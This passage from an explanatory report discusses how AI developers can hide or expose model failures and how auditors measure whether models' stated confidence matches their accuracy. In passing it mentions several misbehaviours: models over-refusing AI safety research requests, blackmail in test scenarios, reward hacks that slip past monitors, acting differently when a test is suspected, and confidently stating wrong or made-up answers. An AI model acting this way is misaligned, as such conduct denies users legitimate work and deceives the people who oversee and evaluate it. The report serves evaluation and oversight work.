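Developers can also hide failures after training, by changing a model's answers while people use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against several kinds of misuse. If a request seemed to involve risky biology or cybersecurity, an older model answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with building frontier language models, but that the company would limit the model's effectiveness in a way "not visible to the user", for example by modifying the prompt. Willison (2026) preserves this passage from the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests.

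Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems with weaker protections. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own requests could have been much larger, about 30% if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they produced 1%.

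Someone in one of these organisations who got poor code from Fable 5 couldn't have told whether the model lacked the ability, had made a mistake or was being held back. An outside evaluator would have had the same problem and might have underestimated the model. Anthropic disclosed the practice on one page of a 319-page document, but the disclosure didn't help anyone interpret a particular answer.

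Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces the company's serious reason for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard tells people which requests trigger it, so they can reword those requests until one gets through. To stay effective, it has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, whereas a hidden safeguard can be much narrower.

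Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still thinks the hidden version was far worse. He argues that openly switching models in 0.3% of cases would do less damage than secretly weakening answers in 0.03%, if the secrecy makes people suspicious of 3% of their requests. Counting only the affected requests, this would be true only if a secretly weakened answer did more than ten times as much harm as a visible switch. But if doubting an answer does a tenth as much harm as a visible switch, then doubts about 3% of requests do as much harm as visible switches in 0.3%, even before counting the harm from the weakened answers.

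Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes the replacement safeguard. In the company's apps, an older model answers and the user sees which one. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a machine-readable reason. The card's changelog records that the safeguard changed, but the card no longer includes the original description, so readers who want it depend on copies such as Willison's. For later models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users will get a notice and a label on the answer.

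Even a visible switch can complicate an audit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 misclassified some science questions in independent tests as cybersecurity or biology requests and handed them to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The software recorded this in a separate log, not in the answer. The log let the evaluators report one set of results for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and another that included Opus 4.8's contributions. They couldn't have separated the two under the original hidden safeguard.

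### The claims of people harmed today

It is unfair to ask a patient to accept a wrong dose so that an auditor can later learn from it, because the patient gets none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk. People who can't easily check an answer, such as children or someone in a crisis, would also bear more of the harm than experts.

The formula supports this objection when catching an error doesn't undo the harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to harm himself, or gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the damage may be done by the time anyone notices. In these cases *C* is nearly as large as *S*, so the expected harm is close to *eS* whatever *d* is. Developers should prevent such outputs by any means that works, including crude ones.

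But this objection doesn't justify discarding the evidence, because a filter can stop an answer from reaching the user and still record that the model produced it. Model B's 34 additional silent errors per thousand also harm users today, as do faults that last longer because nobody notices them. The objection is a strong argument against leaving a harmful failure in a public product just to keep it observable, but only a weak one against keeping records.

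A quick fix to the symptom can also leave the failure available for study. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to the system card, it largely dealt with this on its own website by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, and is working on a training fix for future models. Testers who reach the model without those instructions can presumably still observe the original problem. But other companies' apps built on the same model may also lack the protection, so a prompt change shouldn't be the final fix.

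According to its April update, Anthropic also chose not to correct certain issues in Mythos Preview, such as whistleblowing, because it hadn't studied their causes closely enough for a principled fix. Waiting makes sense while a behaviour is rare and does little damage, but it would be hard to defend if the behaviour were injuring people.

### Easing the conflict

Many improvements reduce harm without making failures harder to find, so developers have no reason to hold back on them. If a model gives wrong opening hours because its database is out of date, updating the database removes both the error and its cause. If a model says "I don't know" where it used to guess, the user sees that an answer is missing instead of getting a possible error they might not notice.

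Where a filter is necessary, the developer can keep a record of what it blocks. Suppose a model produces 20 harmful answers in every 10,000, and a filter stops 95% of them. One reaches users and 19 are logged. If an update triples the model's rate of harmful answers, few users would notice the increase from 1 to 3 in 10,000, but the number logged would rise from 19 to 57. The log doesn't include harmful answers that the filter misses, so someone also has to check a sample of the answers that reach users.

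Keeping records can hinder auditors as well as reduce users' privacy. Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic retain data for 30 days, partly to detect misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, refused to run its verified evaluations under this rule because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. A shorter retention period or a separate test environment for trusted evaluators could avoid this.

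Another approach is to keep some detectors out of training. Suppose a model has 100 faults and a detector finds 90 of them. If developers train the model until the detector finds nothing, at best 10 faults will remain, and the detector can't find any of them. A second detector that wasn't used in training might still find some.

Anthropic says it keeps its monitoring and alignment audits out of training and uses them as a final test. When an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a simpler test that reproduces it and uses that test to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a source separate from both tests. This separation makes it less likely that a model learns to pass the final test while keeping the fault.

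The separation isn't complete, because developers still decide what to repair based on what the monitors find. The monitors also miss some failures. In one check, they flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks seriously enough for the company to act. The hacks they didn't reliably detect included a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. Outsiders can't verify from the published account that Anthropic keeps everything separate, and the errors with reasoning text show that such rules can fail by accident. An auditor's own unpublished tests are safer in this respect, provided the developer can't copy the questions.

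Developers can also keep a version of the model without the safeguards. For many of its tests of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic used an early version meant to help with any request, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Such a version is also the most dangerous one if it leaks or is stolen, so outside testers need secure access. It is an imperfect substitute for the final model. Anthropic didn't directly compare the two versions' abilities, and the early version sometimes considered refusing or holding back anyway. A version without safeguards also can't reveal faults that the safeguards introduce, so auditors need to test both versions.

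The most durable solution is to fix the cause of a failure before suppressing its symptoms. Anthropic noticed that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, and traced the refusals to an imbalance in its existing safety training data, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without adding any training on safety research requests, which could have stopped the refusals without fixing their cause. Those requests could therefore still serve as an independent test of whether the repair had worked.

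Finding a cause can take a long time. Anthropic took several months to repair another problem, a tendency to resort to blackmail in some test scenarios. If a failure is dangerous, the company has to restrict or filter the model in the meantime, and the record of what the filter blocks can help the company find the cause.

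## How is the match between stated confidence and reliability measured?

An auditor can test a model's stated confidence without help from its developer. The auditor asks the model questions with known answers and has it state the probability that each of its answers is correct. The auditor then grades the answers, groups them by stated confidence, and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. If about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct, the model is calibrated at that level.

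A prompt that asks a model for its confidence has to explain what the number means. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to choose one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is right for a pure guess. They replace each refusal with a random option at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is. Graders should mark the answers without seeing the confidence, since "99% sure" might sway them in a doubtful case.

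*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it. If so, a model's stated 90% has no fixed meaning until someone has checked how often its 90% claims are correct.

### An audit of 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only four levels of confidence.

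| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | +10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% | +8 points |
| 60% | 200 | 124 | 62% | −2 points |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 72% | +5 points |

The model's average confidence is 77% and its accuracy is 72%, so it is overconfident by 5 points overall. It is too confident about its best answers and not confident enough about its worst, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

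A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 95% and 80% lie below it, which means overconfidence, and those for 60% and 30% lie above it. The line through the points is flatter than the diagonal because confidence drops by 65 percentage points from the top group to the bottom one, while accuracy drops by only 45.

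Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. For this audit it is

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.078

So the stated confidence is off by 7.8 percentage points for a typical answer. Two variants are also common. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, here 0.084, is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight.

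A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. For example, a second model might also get 720 of the 1,000 questions right but state 72% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is exactly 0. But its confidence doesn't help an auditor who has time to check 100 answers decide which 100 to check.

### Splitting the Brier score

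An audit can also use the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used as a training penalty. An answer given at 95% confidence scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong. The average over the audit is 0.1896, compared with 0.2016 for the model that always says 72%. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks the two models more sensibly than ECE does.

The score also splits into three parts:

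Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, *a*, and equals *a*(1 − *a*). At 72% it is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016.

Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. It is the weighted average of the squared differences:

0.4 × 0.13² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.32² = 0.0190

More than half of this comes from the smallest group, the 100 answers given at 30% confidence, because their accuracy is furthest from the overall 72%. The 300 answers given at 80% confidence add nothing because their accuracy is exactly 72%.

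Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.0070 here. The name is misleading because a high value is bad. The whole sum is 0.2016 − 0.0190 + 0.0070 = 0.1896. (It is exact only when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Otherwise small extra terms appear.)

A model that assigned 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would have a resolution of 0.2016 and a score of zero. The audited model's resolution is about 9% of that. Its main weakness is therefore that its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, and its miscalibration is a smaller problem.

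Miscalibration is also easier to fix. If software relabels every 95% as 85%, every 80% as 72%, every 60% as 62% and every 30% as 40%, the reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.1826, while resolution stays the same. The auditor has to test the new labels on fresh questions, because they were chosen to fit the original 1,000 answers.

Comparing the Brier scores of models with different accuracy can mislead. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the audited model, because it makes so few errors. Its stated confidence still never helps anyone find an error.

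### Finding the errors

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half.

The audit has 720 right answers and 280 wrong ones, which make 201,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 55.4% of these pairs, the wrong answer does in 19.6%, and the two are tied in 25.0%. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.554 + 0.125, or about 0.68.

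Many ties occur because the model uses only four levels. A model that used more levels might do better if the finer distinctions carried some information.

A risk-coverage curve shows how ranking answers by confidence can guide a practical decision. Suppose an organisation accepts only answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of all answers it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

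| Accept answers stated at | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 15.0% | 60 |
| 80% or more | 70% | 20.6% | 144 |
| 60% or more | 90% | 24.4% | 220 |
| Any level | 100% | 28.0% | 280 |

The last column gives the number of silent failures if the software treats every lower confidence as a flag. Accepting only the top group cuts them from 280 to 60, but a reviewer then has to check 600 answers, 380 of them correct, to find the other 220 errors. An organisation that can tolerate 5% errors can't reach that rate with any confidence threshold, because even this model's most confident answers are wrong 15% of the time. With perfect discrimination, the organisation could accept 72% of the answers with no errors.

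The measures disagree about the three models, so an auditor should report more than one of them.

| | Audited model | Always says 72% | Audited model, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.078 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1896 | 0.2016 | 0.1826 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 15% | 28% | 15% |

For the second model, all answers tie, so the 40% that the organisation accepts are a random selection.

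The risk-coverage curve slopes downwards when a model's more confident answers are wrong more often, as with the four small models that Mason and Anand tested. An organisation that kept only such a model's most confident answers would have a higher share of errors than if it kept every answer.

### How many answers are enough?

A different 1,000 questions would have given slightly different results. For a group of *n* answers with accuracy *a*, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

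*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For the top group, the interval is 85% ± 3.5 points, or 81.5% to 88.5%. The stated 95% is far outside it, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. For the group at 60%, the interval runs from about 55% to 69%, which includes 60%, so the audit has found no miscalibration. The result for the group at 30% is borderline because its interval starts at 30.4%. With four groups to test, there is a chance of up to 19% that at least one would look miscalibrated at the 5% level even if none were.

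The auditor can also work out beforehand how many answers to collect. Suppose a model claims 95% and the auditor wants to notice if its true accuracy is 90%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed is

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.05² ≈ 185

The auditor would need about 1,030 answers to detect a true accuracy of 93%. Distinguishing a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time takes about 435 answers from each, because both accuracies now have to be estimated.

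All of these answers must come from the same confidence group. The audited model states 95% confidence in two out of five answers, so the auditor needs about 460 questions to get 185 of them. Getting 185 answers at 30% would take about 1,850 questions, because the model states that confidence in only about one answer in ten.

Repeating a question adds less information than the number of answers suggests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model the same 200 questions three times. The 600 answers show how much a model varies between runs, but a model that is confidently wrong about a question will often be wrong about it all three times.

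### The bias in ECE

Chance errors also don't cancel out in ECE. If a group's measured accuracy is 3 points too high or 3 points too low, ECE counts 3 points of error either way because it uses absolute values. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate therefore overstates the error within the chosen groups, even for a perfectly calibrated model, whose true error is zero.

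A perfectly calibrated model that uses the same four confidence levels in the same proportions as the audited one will have an ECE of about 0.018 on average with 1,000 answers. With 100 answers, the average rises to nearly 0.06, not far below the miscalibrated model's 0.078. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that using the uncorrected ECE as a test will reject well-calibrated models too often.

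ECE also depends on the number of groups. If the auditor puts all 1,000 answers into one group, the audited model's ECE falls from 0.078 to 0.05, because overconfidence in some answers cancels underconfidence in others. If each answer gets its own group, a perfectly calibrated model with a stated confidence of 80% is off by 0.2 on each right answer and 0.8 on each wrong one, for an ECE of 0.32. Because the choice of groups can hide real errors or create false ones, two published ECEs are hard to compare unless both studies grouped their answers in the same way.

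Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* estimates the bias by simulation.

1. For each group, draw a new accuracy from a bell curve centred on the observed one, with a spread that depends on the number of answers.
2. Calculate the ECE from these simulated accuracies.
3. Repeat many times and take the average.
4. Subtract the original ECE from this average. The difference is the estimated bias.
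5. Subtract the bias from the original ECE.

For the audit of 1,000 answers, this lowers the ECE only from 0.078 to about 0.076. With the same percentages from 100 answers, the ECE would fall to about 0.055. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the repeated draws with an integral, which is faster.

The auditor can correct squared gaps without a simulation. Subtracting *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) from each group's squared gap lowers the reliability term in the audit from 0.0070 to 0.0062. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a study of medical predictions, notes that its version of this correction matches one that meteorologists had already published for weather forecasts. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a range of plausible values for the squared error, which is more useful to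 an auditor than a single corrected number.

These corrections deal with chance, but they don't help if the groups are badly chosen, for instance if nearly all the answers fall between 90% and 100% and the auditor uses ten equal intervals. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) mentions two alternatives. Adaptive ECE sets the boundaries so that each group has about the same number of answers. Smooth ECE has no boundaries and compares each answer with its neighbours, giving the closest ones the most weight. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a smooth version alongside the ordinary one, because with fixed groups a change from 89.9% to 90% can move an answer into another group. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) treats the number and type of groups as sources of bias and measures that bias.

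*V-ECE* (2026) shows that knowing only which answers are overconfident and which are underconfident is enough to estimate the ordinary, unsquared error without bias. In the audit, the model is overconfident in its 700 answers at 95% and 80%, where its stated probabilities add up to 620 right answers and it got 556, which is 64 fewer. In the other 300, they add up to 150 and it got 164, which is 14 more. Adding the two gaps gives 78 per 1,000 answers, the ECE of 0.078, without using the accuracy of any individual group. Mistakes about the direction also matter least where the model is nearly calibrated, because the gap there is small.

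### Confidence in words

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. Most see phrases like "probably" or "I'm not certain, but", and an auditor can group answers by these phrases. Suppose a model answers 500 questions without a hedge and gets 430 right (86%), answers 300 with "probably" and gets 210 right (70%), and answers 200 with "I'm not sure, but" and gets 90 right (45%). Because the phrases can be ranked by confidence, the auditor can calculate AUROC without assigning a probability to each one, and here it is 0.70.

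Calibration needs numbers, and they have to come from readers. The auditor can show people the phrases and ask how likely they think each answer is to be right. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 70% of the time, but half of the readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 90%. Their average estimate of 75% is only 5 points too high. But the first half are 10 points too cautious and the second half 20 points too trusting, so the average error is 15 points. The auditor should therefore calculate the size of each reader's error before averaging.

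A second language model can turn phrases into percentages more cheaply than people can, and it applies the same interpretation to every answer. That interpretation may differ from people's, though, so someone still has to compare a sample of the model's percentages with ones that people assign.

The unhedged answers, which make up half of the model's answers, deserve the most attention. If readers take a plain statement to be 98% certain and such statements are right 86% of the time, readers' confidence in these answers exceeds their accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the answers contain no word that an auditor could search for.

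### Long answers

A single confidence level for a long answer is ambiguous because it could apply to each claim or to the whole answer. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Saying "I'm 95% sure of this" would therefore overstate the reliability of the biography as a whole, even though it is accurate for a typical claim.

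The usual solution is to split the answer into separate, checkable claims, grade each claim and assign it a confidence, and then calculate the same measures over claims instead of answers. The confidence can come from asking the model about each claim afterwards, or from generating the answer several times and counting how often the claim reappears. Someone reading the original text sees neither number, so to measure the confidence the text expresses, the auditor has to score its hedges and count every unhedged claim as confident.

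According to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026), a system with a good estimate of uncertainty can flag an answer, abstain, or pass the question to a larger model, a system that searches for sources, or a person. A more modest use, which requires confidence for each claim, is to mark the few sentences on a page that most need checking.

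Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If a model has confused two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. Fifty answers with 20 claims each contain 1,000 claims, but they carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. A standard approximation for the effective number is

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is the correlation between the results for two claims in the same answer. With *r* at 0.1, the 1,000 claims are worth about 345. With *r* at 0.2, they are worth about 208.

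Grading claims also doesn't account for what the answer omits. A model could raise its accuracy by making only safe claims, so evaluators should report the number of correct claims as well as the share that are correct. A simpler method is to ask the model to predict what share of its claims will turn out to be correct. If it predicts 90% and 14 of 20 are correct (70%), it was off by 20 percentage points. This takes one question per answer, but it can't show which claims to check.

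### Results for recent models

Calibration results for 2026 models vary widely between tests. The most thorough recent test is *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026. It has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words in famous books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning effort, 0.121 at high effort and 0.141 at low effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

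One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each, and scored 0.105. Splitting the Brier score suggests that the volunteer was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at judging which answers to doubt, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating that figure every time. Its actual confidence improved on this by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, so the same strategy would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual confidence improved on that by 0.103. This difference is large, but the human baseline is only one person.

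The paper's claim that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated also has very little support, because Gemini and Claude have the same score to three decimal places.

The best models in that test were often underconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, strong models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right far more often than that. The options were probably not equally plausible, and the prompt had suggested 25 as the number for a guess. Refusals may have affected the OpenAI models' results, because these models often declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books and were scored as if they had guessed on questions they might have answered correctly.

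Other tests have found overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) asked models from six laboratories to state their confidence from 0 to 100 when they answered questions as agents. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers at 90 or above. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. The interval around that accuracy is about ± 7 points, so the overconfidence is real, though its size is uncertain. In the other condition, called "buried", 118 of 123 answers were at 90 or above, and 81.4% of these were right. Only one of the remaining five was right, so flagging every answer below 90 would have caught 4 of about 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence levels, which gives an auditor more information.

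*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. These were the best results, but the paper does not rate any model as well calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy at the highest level of confidence matters more to a user than the average error, and it was under 1 point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude and 12 for Gemini. A user who accepted only the most confident answers could have relied on GPT-5.2's stated confidence but would have been misled by Gemini's.

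In the largest public ranking, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model answers 2,500 very hard academic questions and states its confidence in each answer. Another model grades the answers. In November 2026 the most accurate model got 54.8% right and had an RMS calibration error of 39 points. No listed model had an error below 20 points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's results for several well-known models as of May 2026. The last column below is a calculation of roughly what error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

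| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which shared first place in *ConfidenceBench*, was hardly better calibrated here than a model that always states full confidence. The model just above it in Scale's November ranking had almost the same accuracy (46.5%) but a calibration error of 20, so hard questions don't necessarily make a model overconfident.

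These errors are larger than they would be in ordinary use because human reviewers only considered questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Mistakes in the answer key also add to the measured error when a model is confident and right but is marked wrong. An older version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Scale has revised the questions more than once.

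Huang and colleagues calculated ECEs from token probabilities instead of stated confidence. On short factual questions, the five base models had ECEs between 0.017 and 0.097, and the tuned versions between 0.262 and 0.400, in line with the loss of calibration after post-training described earlier. These ECEs differ from the *ConfidenceBench* figures in both the signal measured and the questions used.

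Results for the newest models are scarce. Scale lists an accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often. Both can be true if Opus 5 attempts questions that Opus 4.8 would have declined.

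## What makes a confidence audit hold outside the test?

An audit of 1,000 answers measures how one version of a model answered those questions under those conditions. A hospital needs to know whether answers the model gives with 90% confidence will still be right about 90% of the time next month, when different people ask about other topics and phrase their questions differently. Each step below guards against one way that a good test result can fail to hold in later use.

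| Step | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sample questions from real use, with extra ones on rare topics | A good average hides a bad group |
| Write fresh questions and fix the answers first | The model has memorised the answers, or the grading bends towards a hoped-for result |
| Include questions that have no answer | A model that always answers looks reliable |
| Vary the wording, stakes and language | Calibration holds for only one kind of prompt |
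| Repeat every run | The audit misses failures that come and go |
| Ask agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task | The result depends on when the auditor asked |
| Compare the test with real use | The model behaves differently when it suspects a test |
| Repeat the audit after every update | The result describes a model that nobody uses any more |
| Plant a known fault | The auditors would have missed a real one |

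### Choosing the questions

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. On 98% of the questions users ask, it is right 95% of the time. The other 2% are about drug interactions, and on those it is right 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 94.4%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.006, and an audit of 1,000 answers couldn't distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated model. But a pharmacist who asked it about drug interactions would get wrong answers more than a third of the time.

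A random sample of 1,000 real questions would include about 20 on drug interactions. Suppose the auditor compares 50 topics of this size and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. The auditor would then report a problem only if at least 6 of the 20 answers were wrong, which has about a 75% chance of happening here. If drug interactions made up only 0.5% of use, the sample would include about 5 questions on them, and the chance of detecting the problem would fall to about 5%. So the auditor should ask extra questions on rare topics where mistakes are harmful.

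The auditor should weight each topic by its share of real use so that those extra questions don't distort the overall figure. If 200 of the 1,000 test questions are about drug interactions, raw accuracy is 89%, but weighted accuracy is 94.4%. The auditor should also choose the topics before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one that looks bad.

Published questions may have been in the model's training data, so a model can be right and confident about them for reasons that don't apply to new questions. To address this, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, reworded the questions of a real, retired medical exam. They tested whether 12 models could extract eight details about each of the 60 questions, such as its chapter and difficulty. Two medical educators independently prepared a key for all 480 values, and the researchers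 applied the same rules about spaces and commas to every model's output. An auditor can go further by giving a third party a hash of the questions, answer key and grading rules before the first run, to prove later that nobody changed them.

Unanswerable questions test whether a model knows when to decline, but their share of the test affects how well calibrated the model appears. Suppose a model answers every answerable question at 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right. It also answers 30% of the unanswerable ones with the same confidence. If half of the test is unanswerable, as in Mason and Anand's experiment, only 69% of the model's answers will be right. If 3% of the questions in real use are unanswerable, 89% of its answers will be right. The model would look badly overconfident on the test even though it is almost perfectly calibrated in real use, so the auditor should report results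 for the two kinds of question separately.

Each unanswerable question also needs an answerable counterpart, such as a question about a real but obscure researcher to match one about an invented researcher. Otherwise a model could score well by declining to answer anything unfamiliar.

### Changing the conditions and repeating the run

Two wordings, two levels of stakes and two languages make eight versions of each question. If the auditor asks the same questions in every version, a difference in results between versions can't come from one set of questions being harder.

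Rewording a question shouldn't affect a model's accuracy or confidence much, but changing the language may well lower its accuracy, and its confidence should then fall by about the same amount. If a model is right 85% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili but states 85% confidence in both, its confidence in Swahili is 25 points too high, which a test in English can't reveal. A model has good reason to abstain more often when the stakes are higher, such as when a nurse is about to act on the answer. But higher stakes don't change the evidence, so the probability the model gives for a particular answer should stay the same.

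Repeating a run can reveal failures unrelated to the difficulty of the questions. Zhang and colleagues had each model do the whole task three times. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 got everything right in two runs and failed completely in the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one perfect run and refused the task twice. According to the paper, a single run would have ranked such models among the best, but that is true only if the run succeeded, which was the less likely outcome for Gemini.

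Three runs are still very few. A model that fails in a third of its runs has a 30% chance of passing all three, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. A model that passes all three could still have a true failure rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Some of the failures came from the service around the model. Kimi K2.6 reached a limit on its use of tools, and MedSeek, a medical education model, timed out without a message. This is another reason to test a product as its users see it. The experiment didn't involve asking the models how confident they were, but a confidence audit has to count failed runs too, because otherwise it would measure calibration only when things went well.

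Repeating a test doesn't expose errors that recur each time. GPT-5.5 completed all three runs but got all eight details right for only 26% of the questions, mainly because it shortened one of those details. On one question, four models independently replaced the examiner's label for how well students should know the material with a label of their own. An auditor who relied on agreement between models instead of the answer key might have accepted the new label.

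Zhang and colleagues completed all 36 runs within ten days to reduce the risk that an update would interfere. An auditor who wants to track a model for longer should record its version and repeat the same set of questions after every update, so that the results can be compared directly. Adding new questions each time guards against leaks. OpenAI similarly warns in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that evidence that was sufficient for one generation of models may not be for the next.

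### Asking agents for their chance of success

An agent's task may involve hundreds of steps, so the most useful confidence estimate is usually the probability that the whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. One agent tried to fix or extend a piece of software, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not the results of the tests that decided the outcome.

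| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

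An auditor who asked Claude for its confidence only at the three-quarter mark would have found it underconfident by 10 points, while one who asked only at the end would have found it overconfident by 34. The drop in Claude's confidence during the task also did little to predict failure, because it was similar in successful and failed runs. At the three-quarter mark, Claude's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

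Seeing the finished work seemed to make the agents slightly worse at judging it. AUROC was higher for estimates made before the task than for those made afterwards for all three models (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), although the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassured the reviewers. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a neat solution, but the solution failed.

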